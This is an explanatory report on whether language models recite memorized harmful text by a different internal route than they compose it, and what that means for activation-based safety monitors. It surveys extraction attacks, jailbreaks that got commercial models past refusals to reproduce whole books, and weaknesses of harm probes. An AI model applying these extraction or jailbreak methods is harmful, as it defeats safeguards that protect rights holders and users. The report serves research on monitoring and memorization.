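# Verbatim memorization as a separate internal route to harmful text in language models

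## What verbatim memorization is, and why it matters for safety monitoring

A large language model can produce a harmful passage by repeating memorized text or by composing something new. A model given the opening lines of a well-known extremist tract may continue it word for word because the tract appeared many times in its training data. The same model, asked for a paragraph of abuse against some group, may write one that appears in no training document. A reader may find the two outputs equally harmful and be unable to tell which is the copy. Whether the model does the same thing internally in both cases is mostly an open question.

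Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, or nearly so. Recitation is outputting such a passage, and composition is producing text that copies no training passage. Recited harm is harmful text that a model recites, and composed harm is harmful text that it composes. Harmful text can be either toxic text (abuse, hate speech, incitement) or hazardous text (usable instructions for serious harm, such as how to make a nerve agent), and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the other.

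### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one token, the program appends it to the sequence, and the calculation repeats.

The model acquires these probabilities in training. *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorize (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), describes three usual stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and other documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to give specified responses to specified prompts. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train it towards answers that human raters prefer. An extremist tract would normally enter the training data in pretraining, while the tendency to refuse harmful requests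 comes mostly from the later stages.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they then stay fixed for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and they change with every token. A memorized passage must be stored in the weights in some form, because nothing else carries over from training into use. A monitor that runs while the model is in use, however, reads its activations.

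Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back in. Layers have two main parts. Attention heads move information between positions, so a name from ten lines earlier can influence the next word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

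The model runs the same layers in the same order whether it recites memorized text or composes new text. So if recitation has a "route" of its own, that route would have to consist of particular attention heads, weights, or activation patterns within those layers, rather than a separate component that switches on.

### Measuring memorization by extraction

Researchers usually test for memorization through a model's output because nobody can read a passage directly off the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extraction, which means reconstructing specific training text in the model's output, from memorization, which covers reconstruction by any means of examining the model. Successful extraction is good evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt proves little, since a better method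 might have worked. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that extraction tests inherently underestimate what a model has memorized.

The standard test splits 100 tokens of known training text into a 50-token prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a 50-token suffix, which is the target. The tester uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so produces one fixed continuation. The passage counts as extracted if every token of that continuation matches the suffix. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe this as the most common procedure in research and in developers' release reports. They used a looser procedure to extract long stretches of novels from commercial models.

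Commercial systems often sample instead. They choose at random among the likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, so that the same prompt gives different text each time. Whether the model recites a passage then becomes a matter of probability. The probability of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything that came before:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

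The product of many per-token probabilities shrinks quickly. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the model recites it on roughly three prompts in five. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is roughly one prompt in 200. Ordinary prose has many places where several words would fit, and a model that has not memorized the passage will divide the probability among them, so even a modest probability for a long passage is strong evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues use a threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to an average of about 0.87 per token.

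Greedy decoding can miss passages that sampling would readily produce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding matched the training text for 36 tokens, then diverged and never returned to it because the true next token was only the model's second choice. Under sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the full continuation, so 14 tries would give a better than 90% chance of producing it at least once. For a smaller Pythia model and 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages, while sampling with enough tries could extract 9.04%.

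Given enough tries, a model could produce a text by luck rather than from memory. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 tries per passage, 0.3% of these unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so the two sets probably differed in more than their presence in training, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to luck.

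### Why exact match is too narrow

A test that requires 50 identical tokens misses a recitation with one changed comma. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter from this kind of exact-match definition to show how much memorized text it misses. In their experiments, the filter used a list of every ten-token run that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, a large public training set. At every step, it checked whether the model's next token would complete a run on the list and, if so, made the model use another token. The output therefore could not contain an exact copy of any listed run.

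The filter made outputs less similar to the originals, but the models still produced close copies. They misspelled a word, changed the spacing or replaced "and" with "&", then continued the passage. A similar filter in GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, failed in much the same way. It stopped the output when the researchers prompted Copilot with the start of a famous square-root routine from the video game Quake, but when they translated the variable names into French, Copilot wrote out the routine with French names. The researchers also counted memorized passages again using a text-similarity score instead of exact match. In the worst case the count doubled, though they warn that the score can overcount or undercount.

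Hazardous instructions that a model recalls from memory with a few synonyms swapped in are as usable as the original. Classifying them as composed because they share no ten-token run with the original would put them in the wrong group when memorized and composed text are compared.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate the total probability of near-verbatim continuations, meaning those that a small number of token edits would turn into the true suffix. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact suffix has a probability of about 0.14 under the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model, and including just two near-copies raises the total to about 0.36. Computing the full sum is infeasible because allowing only two substitutions in 50 tokens already gives more than a trillion variants,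 so the method searches for the most probable variants and reports a lower bound. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, including near-verbatim copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

A word-for-word match can also mislead in the opposite direction. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model completed exactly, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the particular passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, so most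 of the remaining completions seem to have come from other versions of the same text.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classifies memorized text as recitation if it has at least six duplicates in the training data, reconstruction if it follows a predictable pattern, and recollection otherwise. This report uses "recitation" more broadly, for any memorized passage, however rare. Recollection made up 4.49% of memorized text in the paper's smallest model and 11.34% in its largest. If harmful text follows the same pattern, a small model is more likely to have memorized a widely copied manifesto than an obscure one, and larger models may hold more of the obscure material too.

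Hartmann and colleagues note that no clear line separates memorization from generalization. They list facts, ideas and writing styles, as well as exact wording, among the things a model can memorize. A model that composes a new paragraph of abuse also draws on memory, because it will reuse slurs and stock accusations from the training data, but it does not rely on its memory of one passage.

### The assumption behind internal monitors

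Developers can check for harmful output by reading what a model writes or by examining what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls these behavioural and mechanistic monitoring. A common tool for mechanistic monitoring is the probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. Researchers train harm probes to distinguish harmful requests or responses from harmless ones.

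Using a harm probe to catch harmful output assumes that such output comes from a harmful internal state, so a monitor can watch for that state. Anthropic's company post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* comes close to stating this assumption. It says that when Claude processes a dubious request, patterns reflecting something like "this seems harmful" appear in its activations before it has formulated a response. The safeguard, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents in technical form, runs a probe on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for closer checking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that game their objectives, and treats internal signals as an early indicator of "misaligned computation".

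A "harmful internal state" can mean either that the network represents some text as harmful or that it is in the middle of the computation that produces harm. The evidence for the first is stronger. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical models, found that the internal state signaled that a request was harmful while the model was still reading it, whereas the refusal took shape only during generation. Because that signal is a reaction to the input, it does not show what happens when a model goes on to produce the harmful answer.

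*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested two internal monitoring probes, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests. On the most mildly worded harmful requests, both were 3.2 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. This suggests caution about relying on internal monitors to catch harmful text recited from memory, because that text reaches the user only when the model has not refused.

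Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether a monitor needs the activations that actually produced a behaviour. They trained some monitors on those activations and others on activations from a reworded or reformatted version of the same exchange. Using the original activations helped, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests covered flattery of users and hidden instructions in tool outputs, not harmful text. But if harm probes work the same way, they may mostly detect what the text is about and depend little on how the model produced it. Such probes might therefore work well on harmful text that the model recites from memory.

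Recitation casts doubt on the assumption that a model producing harmful text represents it as harmful. A model composing abuse on request has to represent something of the target and the purpose of the request, but a model continuing a memorized tract may need only a strong association between the preceding tokens and the next one. The prefix that triggers the recitation can be as bland as a title and a date. People can recite a song in a language they do not speak, and a network might likewise output a hateful passage without representing it as hateful anywhere. However, each recited token becomes part of the model's input for the next step. After a few sentences, the input contains hateful text, just as it would if the model had composed the passage, and a probe may react to that.

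A language model might use separate routes to recite memorized harmful text and to compose new harmful text. A probe trained on composed harm could then miss recited harm, and erasing a memorized tract would leave the model just as able to write new abuse. Recitation and composition might instead share one route, so the same probe would catch both and damage to one ability would damage the other. The routes might also be partly shared. For example, different weights might supply the words while the same later layers represent their meaning. A monitor's success would then depend on which layer it reads and how far into the passage it reads.

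No published experiment appears to have compared recited and composed harmful text directly, so the case for each possibility rests on inference from related work. Any two abilities of one network will share some parts, if only those that handle grammar. An overlap between recited and composed harmful text would therefore be hard to interpret without the same comparison on harmless text, such as a memorized software licence and a newly written one.

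## How harmful passages enter training data and how they are extracted

A model can recite a harmful passage only if that passage, or a close copy, was in its training data. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, estimated how much extremist writing is in Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens of English text used to train the OLMo series of open models. Most of Dolma comes from web collections that other developers also use, so they think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on the same documents.

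### Extremist text in Dolma

Governments and researchers define extremism differently, so Nikolaev and Mattheis used three definitions. The British government defines it as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do either. The extremism researcher J. M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid lists typical traits of extremist movements, such as hostility to pluralism and a preference for violence over persuasion.

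Four language models judged 200,000 randomly sampled Dolma documents against each of three definitions. As a consistency check, they also judged every document against all three definitions at once, which should flag more documents than any single definition. Llama 3.3 failed this check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but only 1,262 under the three combined. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, then rechecked every flagged document. Of those flagged by Gemma 4, the most conservative of the four models, it confirmed between 150 and 176 per definition.

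Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the surviving texts, ten for each definition. Ten were extremist, nearly all of them right-wing, and two of those openly called for violence. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The others included news reports about terrorism and political discussions that were hard to judge without local context. About half of the flagged documents therefore seemed to be extremist or hate speech, which suggests roughly 100 such documents in the sample, or one in 2,000.

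Dolma contains about 5 billion documents other than code, so at that rate it would hold about 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Nikolaev and Mattheis treat the estimate as a lower bound because they could not check the documents the models had not flagged. Thirty texts is a small sample for estimating what share of the flagged documents is genuine, but a different 30 would be very unlikely to change that share by a factor of ten. Even if the count is ten times too high, hundreds of thousands remain. The estimate covers only toxic text, as Nikolaev and Mattheis did not look for hazardous text.

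### Which passages a model memorizes

Language models do not memorize most of their training documents word for word. Hartmann and colleagues describe a prefix-and-suffix test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The amount of memorized text rose with how often a passage occurred in the data, the size of the model and the length of the prefix.

A model is more likely to memorize a repeated passage because each time training reaches the passage, it adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. A manifesto copied to hundreds of websites gets hundreds of such adjustments unless the developer removes the duplicates first. Larger models have more weights in which to store rare text. A longer opening distinguishes the passage from others that begin the same way, so a model that fails to continue a passage from 50 tokens may succeed when the tester supplies several hundred, even though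 what it has stored is the same. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reproduce less of their training data, cites earlier research that found memorization is stronger on factual tasks than on reasoning tasks and tends to increase as a model gets better at predicting text.

The text that Nikolaev and Mattheis found in Dolma seems hard for a model to memorize. The documents that Mattheis judged extremist or hateful each came from a different website, and many were message-board comments. Such comments probably occur once or a few times in the data, although the study did not count copies. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, the model mostly did not reproduce Wikipedia word for word, even though other sites copy Wikipedia widely. A model is more likely to reproduce the manifestos, slogans and conspiracy texts that people paste from site to site.

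*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested whether continuing to pretrain language models on selected data would make them less toxic. The models then produced less toxicity without a prompt, but some prompts still led them to produce toxic text. The paper suggests that the models may be "memorizing" toxicity from their original training data, or that toxic examples may be more salient and so harder to unlearn. It did not test either explanation, and a model that had learned to compose abuse without memorizing any particular passage could behave the same way.

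### Extraction from a known opening

The most direct way to extract a passage is to give the model its opening, so the tester must already have some of the text. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the tester can also control how it picks each token and see each token's probability. Users of commercial models can usually only send prompts and read the replies, and developers train these models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages.

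Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models under those conditions in August and September 2025. They supplied the first sentence or two of a book and asked the model to continue. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end of the book or hit the query limit they had set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied straight away. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. They automatically sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

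The researchers scored each attempt by the share of the book that appeared in long, nearly verbatim stretches, so scattered phrases did not count. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. The jailbreak took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. They recovered only 4.0% of the book from GPT-4.1 because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

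These were the best results. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized heavily, and they picked the settings that worked best for each commercial model. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book. The study shows that a safety-trained commercial model can memorize an entire book, but its figures are weak evidence of how much of an ordinary document such a model memorizes.

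This method is less useful to an attacker when the target is hazardous text, because someone who has the opening of a weapons manual can probably get the rest elsewhere. A user could also trigger recitation by accident by pasting in a quotation from a manifesto, perhaps to ask where it comes from, because the quotation serves as a prefix.

### Extraction by confusing the model

Other attacks need no copy of the target text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that a long, repetitive instruction could make ChatGPT stop following the instruction and output training data. The attack required only ordinary access to the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The output included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, copyright notices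 from computer code and alphabetical lists of countries. In several cases, the model joined two memorized texts, such as two software licences.

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign that separates these leaks from ordinary nonsense. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

Here p(u) is the probability of token u, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 0 when the next token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and about 10 bits when a thousand are. The researchers gave 500 repetitive prompts to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. It stopped repeating in 78% of cases, and usually then produced meaningless text. When it produced memorized text instead, a run of high-entropy tokens came first. Entropy sometimes also rose with nonsense and plain repetition, but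 the rise was typically smaller or shorter.

They then used this observation to build an attack, in which a search algorithm chose short token strings that kept the model's entropy as high as possible. The search requires access to the model's weights. With these strings as prompts, 22.2% of 500 outputs from Llama 2 70B contained at least 50 consecutive tokens that also occurred in public training datasets. The rate was 16.0% for the older Llama 1 65B and 6.0% for the much smaller OLMo 7B. Much of the recovered text was formal or highly structured, such as factual summaries and software descriptions.

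The 22.2% is a share of outputs, not the share of its training data that the model had memorized. Strings of random tokens, chosen without any search, gave 10.8% on the same model, so the search roughly doubled the yield. The repetitive prompts gave only 0.2%, or one output in 500, so they produce few recited passages in which to look for the entropy signal.

Ko and colleagues suggest that memorized text appears in these attacks only after the run of high entropy. That is unlikely to hold for recitation in general, because the first sentence of a famous novel gives a model a strong cue for what comes next. They also compared memorized text only with nonsense and repetition, not with fluent new writing, so their results cannot show whether high entropy distinguishes recitation from composition. The attack is also limited as a way to extract harmful text, because the attacker cannot choose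 what comes out and any extremist passage would have to turn up by chance among the licences and summaries.

### Extraction after fine-tuning

Several developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer can train a commercial model further on new examples without ever having its weights.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to extract books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained each model to expand plot summaries into the original passages of one author's books. They then gave it summaries of passages from other books and collected 100 outputs for each summary. The test covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, and they never tested a model on a book from its own fine-tuning data.

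Some outputs contained more than 460 consecutive words of the original. Fine-tuning a model only on Haruki Murakami's novels made it reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, gave similar results on *The Handmaid's Tale*, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories yielded much less text. The researchers infer that training on real books restores a model's access to text it memorized in pretraining. Books that were more popular on the website Goodreads also tended to yield more text (a rank correlation of 0.70), as one would expect if popular books have more copies online.

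The paper's best-known figure is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The measure behind it counts every run of five or more words that appears in both the book and an output, then pools the matches across all outputs. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measure is invalid. Cooper also co-wrote Ahmed and colleagues' study of commercial models, which used a stricter measure.

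Cooper's first objection is that five-word matches are too short to be good evidence of memorization. The usual threshold is 50 tokens (about 37 words), and five-word phrases often recur by coincidence. For a book with 300 passages, the model generates 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, which leaves many chances for coincidental matches. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave coverage of 20–51% although no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the passage it was supposed to reproduce.

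The prompts may also have supplied some of the words. Each summary was about half as long as its passage and kept the events in order. A capable model that learns from a summary who went where, and when, can write a sentence that shares eight words with the original without having memorized it. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that appeared in both the summary and the output, but this does not catch words that the model took from different parts of the summary and recombined. Cooper says they should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, where every match would be a false alarm.

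One version of the paper breaks down the matches by length. In the tests on other authors, the average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of more than 50 words, which is a little under 3% of the text of an average book. The exceptions were very popular titles. In GPT-4o's outputs, matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

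The same version compares outputs written for one book with the text of an unrelated book and reports average coverage of 11.1%. Coincidence can therefore explain part of the headline figure but not most of it. The comparison cannot measure how much of the text the summaries revealed, though, because they described a different book. The researchers also found almost no correlation between a summary's similarity to its passage and the longest match in the outputs, which is good evidence that the long matches did not come from the prompts. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text. The dispute is over how much it brings out, which, judging by the long matches, is a few percent of most books and large parts of a few others.

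In the longer matches, the models often reproduced a different passage from the one the summary described (39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words). These passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning, so a description of a text's content can trigger recitation without any of the text's opening words. If this also holds for harmful text, a request to write something new in the style of an extremist movement might return part of a real tract. An experimenter would have to check such outputs against the training data before counting them as composed.

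### Whether alignment training removes memorized text

Alignment training, meaning the stages after pretraining, clearly makes extraction harder. Two of the studies measured extraction from the same model before alignment training, after it, and again after fine-tuning the aligned version.

| Study | Model | What it measured | Base model | Aligned model | Aligned model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
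| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book covered by matches of five or more words | Up to 92.0% | 10.5–24.5% | 49.7–80.3% |
| Ko and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Share of outputs with an exact 50-token match | 22.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Cooper's objections apply to the percentages for Llama 3.1, and the range for the aligned model is close to what coincidence might produce. The high figure for the base model is harder to dismiss because its longest match was 2,680 words. In the Llama 2 experiment, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on questions paired with the wrong answers, but the rate of exact matches recovered only slightly. On the newer Llama 3 70B, the same method gave 6.0% exact matches, and 18.8% if up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ.

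The jailbreak results show more clearly that alignment training can leave memorized text in a model's weights, because a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights had not changed since alignment training when it produced nearly all of *Harry Potter*, so the book must still have been stored in them even though the model had been taught to refuse.

Alignment training may still erase some passages. Fine-tuning brought Llama 3.1 back to 80.3% at most, below the base model's 92.0%, and the gap could be text that alignment training had removed or that fine-tuning failed to bring back. GPT-4.1's refusal after one chapter is similarly ambiguous. Developers also use filters outside the model. Liu and colleagues often received an empty reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. A passage may therefore be missing because the model never memorized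 it, the model refused, or a filter blocked it.

An aligned model that declines to continue an extremist tract may still have the tract in its weights, but this is an inference from research on novels. Developers train models against harmful output more broadly than against copying, and this extra training could hide harmful passages more thoroughly or change how the model stores them.

### Harmful text among the extracted passages

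The main extraction studies cover books, web text and personal data such as the Enron emails. None set out to measure how many of the toxic or hazardous passages in a training set a model can reproduce. Nikolaev and Mattheis counted harmful documents but did not test whether OLMo models reproduce them. Because Dolma is public, researchers could run the standard prefix test on those documents and on harmless documents with similar numbers of copies.

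Models may also recite harmful text from their safety training, since its examples include harmful requests. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that open models can reproduce examples from their later training stages. In those stages, chat models are trained on text with special markers around each message. The researchers gave a model only the markers that come before a user's message, and it wrote a complete question and answer. This method requires control over the exact input format, which commercial services do not normally allow.

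The researchers compared the results with the published training data of two models. For OLMo 2 13B, almost none of 100,000 outputs closely matched a training example in wording. They then compared meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Identical texts score 1. This method found many more matches, and they estimate that comparing wording alone misses at least nine in ten. In one case, the output and the training example were the same arithmetic question with different wrong answers to choose from. The pair scored 0.986 for meaning and 0.699 for wording.

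A generated question that closely resembles a training question is probably a memorized copy with small changes, but similarity of meaning is weak evidence of verbatim memorization. Even when the researchers gave OLMo only a marker for the start of a text, without the one for a user's message, its outputs had an average similarity score of 0.857 with their nearest training examples. A model that had only learned what training questions look like could also score well. The evidence from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, is stronger because some of its outputs repeated training questions word for word.

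Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" for any data that steers a model's behaviour, including mathematics, reasoning exercises and safety examples. The examples they discuss are mostly mathematical, and their overall results do not show how often the models recited safety prompts. Even a count of recited safety prompts could overstate how often models output hazardous instructions, because a safety-training example usually pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Hazardous instructions would be more likely to come from examples that show a model both a good answer and a bad one, since the bad answer may contain them.

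## Where a model stores a memorized passage and how it recites one

Researchers need a model's weights and training data to study the internal process of recitation, so most of this work uses a few open models, chiefly GPT-Neo and Pythia, both trained on the Pile. Two studies from 2024 proposed the account that later work has tested. In their account, a few distinctive tokens have an outsized influence as the model reads the prefix, and they help produce an internal state that determines some of the words that follow. Ordinary next-token prediction supplies the rest.

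Neither study was designed to examine harmful text. The passages included newsletter sign-up notices, news articles and code, so applying the results to extremist tracts or weapons instructions is an inference.

### How the prefix triggers a recitation

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it matched for at most ten. To find which tokens in the prefix the recitation depended on, they replaced one token at a time with a random one. In one case, changing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. When a replacement disrupted the recitation, the new continuation was usually still grammatical and sensible.

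Most single changes did less damage, and on average they disrupted memorized passages less than non-memorized ones. This may be because a non-memorized passage has several almost equally likely continuations, so a small change can switch the model from one to another.

A model can recite a memorized passage from a prefix that does not exactly match the training text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia 6.9B altered versions of the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. The model still returned to the original wording when the Dursleys' address was changed to Oak Street, or when "Mr and Mrs Dursley" was changed to "The Dursley family". It wrote something new when the Dursleys were renamed the Kingsleys. Replacements with a similar meaning preserved the recitation more often than random ones, but not always.

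Text after a gap is a much weaker cue for recalling a memorized passage than text before it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained some models to fill in missing text with both sides visible. Even in these models, recall depended heavily on the prefix, and the later text was not enough to bring out a memorized passage. A short prefix can be enough, however. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) examined 20 models from six families and found that Pythia and the code model StarCoder often needed no more than half of a 32-token prefix to recite a memorized passage.

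### Rare tokens and the lower layers

Stoehr and colleagues measured gradients to find the weights involved. A weight's gradient shows how much a tiny change in that weight would change the model's error on a given text. Memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but the gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers, those nearest the input. The paper is inconsistent about whether the lower-layer gradients were also larger in absolute terms than those of other paragraphs, so the shift towards the lower layers is the safer finding.

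Stoehr and colleagues then looked for weights they could change to make memorized paragraphs less likely while affecting other text as little as possible. One attention head near the bottom of the network, head 2 in layer 1, stood out. It attended mostly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency in the training text and the attention it received. The researchers hypothesize that the model might identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

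They also fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the highest gradients for ten steps, to test whether those weights mattered. This removed more of the memorized text, and disturbed other passages less, than fine-tuning every weight. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. The high-gradient weights are therefore important for recitation, but they may not store the passage, since a small change in an early layer can disrupt all the later layers. Another method in the same paper, which copied activations between runs with different prefixes, pointed to other components.

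### Retrieving some tokens and predicting the rest

Huang and colleagues wanted to know what a model would have done if it had never been trained on a passage. They continued training two copies of each of several partly trained Pythia models on almost the same data, but inserted new 256-token texts into one copy's data at regular intervals. These texts came from documents published after the Pile was compiled, so they could not have been in either copy's earlier training data.

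They then ran the copy that had memorized the texts and replaced its activations at one prefix position and layer with activations from unrelated text. Only some of the later tokens depended on the prefix, though all of them should have if it produced a single state that stored the whole passage. Many of the others depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on its opening bracket. The tokens that did depend on the prefix mostly relied on activations in the middle layers, which tend to represent more abstract features than individual words. This may be why a reworded prefix can still trigger the memorized passage.

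The copy that had never seen the texts correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. For the remaining tokens, the researchers transplanted activations from the memorizing copy into it. A transplant could make it produce the next one or two memorized tokens but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the receiving copy used its own attention or MLP weights, which it had learned without the inserted texts. In a few lower layers, only about 30% still worked, so these layers probably hold some of the memorized information.

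Another experiment supports the idea that general language ability fills in the parts of a text that a model hasn't memorized. The researchers shuffled the tokens of each text, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the grammar. The models usually memorized shorter stretches of the shuffled texts than of the originals. Models with more training also memorized longer stretches, even with the same number of exposures.

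Starting a recitation may require more than continuing one. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that perform a particular function. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but others could only continue it. If this holds for harmful passages, a model edited so that it can't start reciting a manifesto might still continue one when a user pastes in the first page.

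### Whether rare and common passages work differently

Prashanth and colleagues sorted memorized passages into three classes, recitation, reconstruction and recollection, according to how many copies were in the training data and whether the text followed a predictable pattern. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether these classes correspond to different attention patterns.

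For each 64-token sample, the researchers recorded how strongly each token attended to each earlier token in three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Each layer's attention forms a grid, so they could train small image-recognition networks to sort the samples into classes. They scored each class by F1, which combines the share of samples assigned to the class that belong to it and the share of the class's samples that the network finds. Their main measure was the lowest F1 of any class.

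The older taxonomy, with non-memorized text as a fourth class, scored 64.7%. A new taxonomy with three classes (non-memorized, guess and recall) scored 89.0%. Guess covers memorized passages whose continuation is largely predictable from the prefix, for example because it repeats the same phrases, and recall covers all other memorized passages.

Sorting into three classes is easier than sorting into four. The paper corrects for this with a scale that puts chance at 0% and perfect sorting at 100%. The new taxonomy scores 83.6%, and the same formula gives the old one about 53%. The gain is therefore real, but little of it comes from the new definition of guessing. Keeping the old reconstruct class and merging the other two memorized classes already scores 87.7%. No longer separating passages by their number of copies helped most. On this evidence, a model may recite an obscure tract in much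 the same way as a widely copied one.

The networks may also have learned to recognize kinds of text. Tokens in a repetitive list attend to earlier copies of themselves, which produces diagonal stripes in an attention grid, and this could happen whether or not the model has memorized the list. High accuracy therefore shows that attention differs between the classes, but not that this difference causes the recitation.

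In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that common and rare passages do differ during training. They estimated how each training update to Pythia models would change the models' error on a passage. For memorized passages with more than five copies, updates from other training text tended to undo the memory, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep it. Those updates interfered little with memorized passages that had fewer copies. This is compatible with the attention results, because the number of copies could affect whether a memory survives training without affecting how the model later recites it.

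Researchers also disagree about whether a model can memorize a text after one exposure. When Huang and colleagues inserted a text into the training data once, Pythia 6.9B could recite at most about 12 tokens of it on average, in the largest-batch test. They found that apparent cases of memorization from a single copy were usually templates, predictable sequences or close variants of other training text. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorize a sequence after one exposure, and that they memorize new random sequences faster after training on others. One-shot memorization is therefore possible, but this result doesn't show that it is common in ordinary pretraining.

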